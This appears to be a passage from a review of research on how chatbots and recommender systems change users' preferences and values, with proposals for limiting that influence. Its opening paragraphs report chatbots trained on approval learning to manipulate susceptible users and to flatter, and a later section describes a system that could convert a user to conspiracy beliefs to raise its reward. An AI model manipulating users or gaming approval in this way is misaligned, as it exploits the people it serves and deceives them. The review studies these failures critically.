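In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to promote. But a developer can also produce a persuasive chatbot unintentionally by training it on users' approval. When Williams and Carroll trained chatbots on simulated approval in 2024, they could only partly stop the chatbots from learning to manipulate susceptible users. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training helped little. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

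Developers have since met a milder form of the problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that built models to predict when users would press "thumbs up", but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often pressed the button at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, so training on it would reward flattery. The team now uses the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the general pattern mathematically. If a model of human preferences gives its highest scores disproportionately to agreeable replies, training a chatbot on those scores makes it even more agreeable.

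Training on approval may not be the only cause of this tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes some disputed evidence of it in models that have had no such training. The paper also cites a study in which eleven models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. An assistant that does this is poorly suited to learning someone's values. If a user says on Monday that work should come first and on Tuesday that family should, it may endorse both, and the values it records will depend on the day it records them.

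Singling out people who are easy to influence is a different fault from agreeing with everyone, and the evidence for it still seems to come from simulated users. The chatbots in the 2024 experiment recognised susceptible users from cues in their background. A sensitivity profile could supply such cues, which is a strong reason not to train a recommender on user approval while it has access to such a profile.

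### Assistants that remember their users

None of these systems was a deployed recommender that adapted to the same person over months. The closest studies look at assistants over five days to four weeks and mostly measure how people feel about the assistant.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, about equally in all three groups. Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than personalisation, although the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Users whose chatbot had a memory increased the amount they revealed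 about themselves faster than users without personalisation did, though they didn't report being more open. A recommender with memory may therefore also receive more personal information from its users.

Akbulut and colleagues did not measure values. They cite two earlier experiments that also found modest effects of personalisation. In one, giving the AI access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend but did not change their emotional health. In the other, tailoring political arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive.

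People may also tell an assistant less once it has information about them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a two-week study of people using a companion with memory. They kept using it about as often and rated it slightly more helpful over time, but their opening accounts of what was on their minds shrank by about 3.4% a day, or roughly a third in total. Shorter messages save users effort, but they also give the system fewer chances to detect that a sensitivity has passed.

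*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest change in a preference. In this study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

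| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The baseline group, which had impersonal topics, hardly changed, so personal conversation caused the shift, and a month of using a chatbot was not enough by itself. This is relevant to any recommender that learns sensitivities through conversation, because it only works if people discuss their fears, losses and convictions. A viewer who explains to a film service why they can't watch hospital scenes gets better recommendations, and may also become a little more inclined to confide in software next time.

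A preference for confiding in an AI is not a value in Schwartz's sense. To find out whether a recommender with memory changes values, a film service could randomly give some users a chat assistant that remembers them, some the same assistant without memory, and some an ordinary menu, for at least six months. Everyone would answer all 57 questions in Schwartz's questionnaire at the start and at the end, with the final round at least a day after their last chat to exclude shifts that last only a few minutes. The researchers would also keep every version of the assistant's profile of each user. If the profile matches the user's values more closely at the end, those versions would help show whether the profile became more accurate or the user moved towards it.

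## Proposals to limit how far a system may change preferences

Knowing exactly how much a service changes its users would not settle how much change is acceptable. A ban on all influence would forbid changes that people seek, for example through a music course or a plan to eat less meat.

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, studied a change that users wanted. More than 300 Spotify users each chose a genre they were curious about, most often classical, and used a tool to explore it. Over six weeks, 251 of them completed all four sessions. By the end, their most-played tracks had moved somewhat closer to the chosen genre. Everyone used the tool, so the study can't show how much they would have changed without it. The tool also listed the genres furthest from each person's taste first, so even this change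 involved some steering.

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) reports a similar result for 110 people in southern Europe who were recommended electronic music daily for twelve weeks. They had not known or liked the genre much before, and they became more open to it. In this study, the researchers chose the genre. A listening record would show much the same shift in both studies, but not whether the listeners had wanted to acquire the taste.

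### Judging a system by how people want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose finding out how users want their preferences to develop and judging the recommender against those wishes. They think the safe-shift method, which penalises changes in preferences that depart from what random recommendations would produce, is promising but incomplete, because it can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

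A person may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them, because so many dishes contain them. A recipe service could fail this person by creating a taste they don't want, or by never recommending mushrooms again after the first refusal. An ordinary recommender would probably stop recommending mushrooms and record this as good personalisation.

People can be ashamed of a taste and still want to keep it. The slasher fan who wishes they watched less gore wants a change, but another fan may be slightly ashamed of the films and happy to go on watching them. A service would therefore have to ask people whether they want a taste to change, as well as whether they approve of it.

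People also care how a change comes about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues call this a preference-change preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Someone who wants to eat less meat may welcome good lentil recipes but not slaughterhouse footage, even if the footage works better. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference, or preference about what to prefer, should not automatically override a strong preference. For example, a viewer who vaguely wishes they liked opera may not want it recommended every evening.

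### Finding out what people want to become

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would work poorly for slow changes. If a viewer's interest in westerns falls by 30 percentage points over 300 films, each film accounts for a tenth of a point on average, and nobody would refuse a film over that. The recommender would have to ask about the cumulative change, for instance whether the viewer minds losing most of their interest in westerns by next year, but no service can yet predict such changes reliably.

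They also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and asking whether it fits. Instagram's Your Algorithm already shows people their inferred interests. But users can confirm that they have an interest without saying whether they are glad to have it.

A third method is to ask people directly about their ideals. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both ratings for a new person from that person's reactions to 42 of the articles. The main experiment had 6,488 participants. It compared recommendations based on actual preferences with those based on ideal preferences, among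 the 2,504 people for whom the two differed.

People were less likely to choose the article that matched their ideals (40% versus 52%) and enjoyed it less (3.52 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale). But they felt better off after reading it (3.91 versus 3.20) and were willing to pay more for the service. A system can evidently learn something about ideals without questioning every user. The experiment covered only one article in one session and did not test whether anyone's tastes moved towards their ideals.

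### When the wish itself changes

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system that must respect meta-preferences might try to change those instead. Suppose a service is not allowed to increase the slasher fan's taste for gore while the fan wants to watch less of it. The service could recommend cheerful videos about people who have stopped feeling guilty over horror films. If the fan then stopped wanting to watch less gore, the rule would no longer apply.

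Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat now but not their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change that too. This is plausible, but they support it by citing philosophical work rather than measurements of people who use recommenders.

Appealing to a preference about the meta-preference raises the same problem again, since that preference can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer by the economist David George. He argues that usually only the ordinary preference changes, so the meta-preference still provides a standard for judging the change. Even if both change, the change can still be judged as long as they don't shift together. However, rewarding a system for satisfying both gives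 it an incentive to shift them together.

A service could reduce this incentive by recording users' wishes before they start and judging itself by that record. It could also ask again after a few weeks without recommendations. But a fixed record would hold people to wishes they may have abandoned for good reasons, and their answers depend on how the service words its questions. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. Users could likewise give different answers to "Do you want to become less sensitive to violence?" and "Do you want to be able to watch war films?", even if both questions are about the same change.

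### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit that doesn't depend on what users say. At each point in time, they compare a user's expected preferences under the system with the expected preferences under a baseline:

divergence at time t = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

The rule then caps each divergence and sets a budget for the total over the whole period.

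Suppose a viewer regularly chooses between comedies and westerns from a fixed test list. The list has to stay the same because what people watch on the service depends on what it offers. Without the service, the viewer would choose each genre half the time, written (0.5, 0.5). With it, they choose comedies 80% of the time, or (0.8, 0.2). Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the distance measures that Kanwal and Tran suggest, compares each pair of shares with the average of the two, here (0.65, 0.35):

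- with the service: 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.65) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.35) = 0.054
- baseline: 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.65) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.35) = 0.047
- divergence: the average of these, about 0.051

The measure is in nats and runs from 0 for identical shares to 0.69 for shares with no overlap. If the operator had set the cap at 0.03, the service would have exceeded it. A shift to (0.7, 0.3) would score 0.021 and stay under the cap.

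The budget penalizes small, lasting shifts more than the cap does. With monthly checks, a viewer who moves immediately to (0.6, 0.4) and stays there adds 0.005 a month, or 0.061 over a year. A viewer who spends one month at (0.8, 0.2) and then returns to the baseline adds 0.051. A budget of 0.055 would therefore forbid the small, lasting shift but permit the large, temporary one, which seems defensible. Weekly checks would roughly quadruple both totals, so a budget is meaningful only if the operator also fixes how often to measure.

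Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline. A viewer's preferences could swing from (0.7, 0.3) one month to (0.3, 0.7) the next and score an acceptable 0.021 both times, although the two months differ by 0.082. A limit on speed would have to compare each month with the one before.

The formula also averages a person's possible futures before measuring the distance. If a service were equally likely to leave the viewer liking only comedies or only westerns, the average would be (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence would be zero. Measuring the distance to each possible future separately and then averaging the distances would fix this.

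Finally, the measure of distance doesn't depend on the direction in which preferences change, so a successful jazz course would exceed a budget that a mildly manipulative feed met. Kanwal and Tran also require that users approve of the result when they look back, but a system must meet every requirement, so approval doesn't exempt it from the budget. Permitting the jazz course would mean raising the limits or choosing a baseline in which the person learns jazz anyway. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

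### No baseline is neutral

The result can depend on which baseline is used. The table shows hypothetical preferences under four baselines for the viewer who now chooses comedies 80% of the time.

| Baseline | Comedies and westerns | Divergence | Within a cap of 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list with the newest films first | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.007 | Yes |
| The viewer a year ago | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.024 | Yes |
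| No film service | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.051 | No |
| A human film tutor | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.086 | No |

The service compares well with the list of new films because, in this example, studios release more comedies than westerns, so the list also pushes the viewer toward comedies. On social media, the equivalent of the list is a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often. The viewer's own past is the only one of the four baselines that can be observed, but anyone who uses it attributes to the service the effects of everything else that happened that year, such as a bereavement or a new friend who dislikes westerns.

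Someone without a film service would probably watch television, where a scheduler chooses the films. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Under that baseline, a system that helped a gambler lose interest in betting would count as a large influence, while one that left the addiction alone would count as harmless. A tutor may be the best comparison for someone who wants to learn, but tutors have tastes too, and an operator could choose one who loves comedies.

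Researchers who study what feeds amplify face the same difficulty. *The Myth of the Algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes amplification as extra reach relative to "some other neutral baseline". Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, doubts that a neutral baseline exists. A proposed US law would have exempted some orderings from liability, such as by date or by average user rating, and Stray asks which of them is neutral. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, consider the term "amplification" too ambiguous to use in law.

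A comparison with a chronological feed can still be informative if researchers make clear that the chronological feed is the baseline. Northwestern University (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% relative to a reverse-chronological one before an election, and by nearly 80% after it. These figures measure how switching between the two feeds changes what people see, but not how far either feed moves people from the preferences they would otherwise have.

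### Eight standards and how they fail

An operator could require a system to pass against every reasonable baseline, but few useful systems would pass. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that each of eight standards for judging a system that can change its user either rewards unwanted influence or forbids too much.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
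| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | Early preferences become locked in |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't improve on that development, and may still cause unwanted changes |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
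| The person's at the present step, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| That of one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| That of every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

In their main example, Bob at first rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that scores each exposure by his rating at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring every exposure by Bob's starting preferences prevents this. But if Bob starts as a believer, the system should keep him one by the same standard, even if he later has doubts.

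Following a person's initial preferences can also lead them to a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even an unhappy one. Once he becomes a poet, he can't stand it. A system that followed his original preference would keep encouraging him to write.

The last standard in the table is their own proposal. It lets a system act only if every version of the person, including any the system could turn them into, would find the result at least as good as having no system. This guarantees that no version is worse off, but in Bob's case the believer and the sceptic want opposite things, so the system can do nothing.

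Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that looks good. Suppose Bob hates his first opera and loves every later one. Many people would be glad that somebody had persisted, but a formula that uses only his ratings must treat opera and conspiracy theories alike.

As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, these examples prove that each standard can fail, but not that failures are common. Many recommendations raise no conflict. For example, hardly any version of a person with a severe phobia of spiders would want to be shown a tarantula without warning.

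Another reply is that giving a veto to every possible version of someone is too strict. Carroll and colleagues discuss a rule from Paul and Sunstein, who accept a nudge if the person afterwards judges themselves better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may also judge themselves better off, and requires approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew's test seems more workable. It protects Bob, who would have refused beforehand, and permits the jazz course. It would forbid introducing a reluctant Bob to opera, but that loss is small if he can still ask for opera himself.

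Kanwal and Tran argue instead that designers have to say openly which changes count as improvements, since doing nothing always passes the strictest standard. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, and are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. That comparison is less reassuring when the helper is a company paid by the hour of viewing rather than a friend, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure makes the problem worse.

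### Autonomy and the influence of ordinary culture

If ratings can't distinguish a new taste for opera from a new taste for conspiracy theories, knowing how the person changed may help. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system has to identify why someone's moral preferences changed before it can determine whether to follow them. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, examine how recommenders affect people's autonomy, their ability to govern themselves. They draw on two kinds of theory, which define autonomy either as acting on motives one endorses as one's own or as being able to recognise and respond to good reasons.

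Recommenders can threaten both abilities. They can exploit mental shortcuts that bypass reflection. They can also change how people see themselves. For example, a service may label someone a horror fan and show them horror every evening until they start to identify with the label. Recommenders can also spread falsehoods, or repeat similar material until people lose practice in questioning it. Bonicalzi and colleagues don't object to influence as such, because a suggestion that someone would never have thought of can help them pursue their own aims. They are most concerned when a system systematically exploits people's weaknesses to serve somebody else's interests.

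Endorsement alone can't rule out manipulation, because Bob the believer endorses his beliefs. Theories based on reasons can rule out his conversion because of how it happened, but it is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between causes of belief that undermine autonomy and those that are just part of life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a similar idea to rate chatbot replies by whether they shift a user's moral judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". The rater has to infer those values from a conversation that may already have affected them.

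The opposing view is that people have no preferences free of outside influence for such limits to protect. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers shape what people want, often without their noticing. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence for this from several fields. For example, values differ between generations in ways linked to the economic security people grew up with, and schools deliberately teach tolerance and self-control. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept most of this and warn against imagining a self isolated from its surroundings. If ordinary culture shapes preferences as much as a feed does, it's unclear why only the feed's influence should be limited.

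This is probably right about the amount of influence, at least over short periods. The feed experiments found only small shifts in opinion, and none reported a change in basic values. The argument rules out a ban on influence, but it doesn't justify every kind. People also criticise cultural influence, for instance when it teaches girls to want less than their brothers. Recommender systems also differ from schools, which don't test different material on each pupil every evening and keep whatever holds their attention longest. That difference supports limits on what a system optimises and how it persuades, more than a limit on how far people's preferences may change.

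### Eight verdicts on one filter

In an invented example, a woman with a fear of needles asks a film service to hide scenes that show them, and says she would like to be less afraid one day. At first, she chooses a hospital drama over a courtroom drama in 20% of test choices. After a year with the filter, she does so in 10%, and says she no longer minds being afraid. Without the filter, the share would have risen to 40%, because she would have got used to seeing the occasional syringe.

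| Standard | Verdict on the filter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her wishes for herself at the start | Fails | She wanted to become less afraid |
| Her wishes for herself at the end | Passes | She no longer wants to change |
| Cap of 0.03, compared with a year ago | Passes | The divergence is 0.010 |
| Cap of 0.03, compared with no filter | Fails | The divergence is 0.063 |
| Approval before and after | Unclear | It depends on what she knew beforehand |
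| Approval by every version of her | Fails | The version who got used to needles would want the films back |
| Autonomy | Passes if the service informed her | She chose the filter and can turn it off |
| Comparison with ordinary culture | Passes | A considerate friend would also skip these scenes |

The two verdicts based on her wishes differ because her fear and her attitude to it changed together, the case George's answer doesn't cover. The comparison with a year ago leaves out the improvement she would have made without the filter. Requiring approval from every version of her would deny her the filter, although she asked for it and it spared her a year of unpleasant moments.

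Whether a user who fears needles approves of a filter that hides them, both before and after using it, depends on what the service asks her. If it asks only whether she wants to avoid needles, she says yes both times. If it also explains that the filter might keep her fear from fading, she may hesitate at the start. Respecting her autonomy also requires that explanation, since she can't weigh a reason she has never heard.

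*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that requirements for disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being should be stronger when a system has more power over people's preferences. For this service, that could mean telling the user about the risk, letting her choose a date to review the filter, and asking her then about her fear as well as her satisfaction.

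Now suppose the service had guessed her fear from her viewing and hidden the films without telling her. Her choices might change by the same amount, so both comparisons with the cap would give the same results as before. But the filter would now fail on the autonomy view, because she never chose it and would not know there was anything to turn off.
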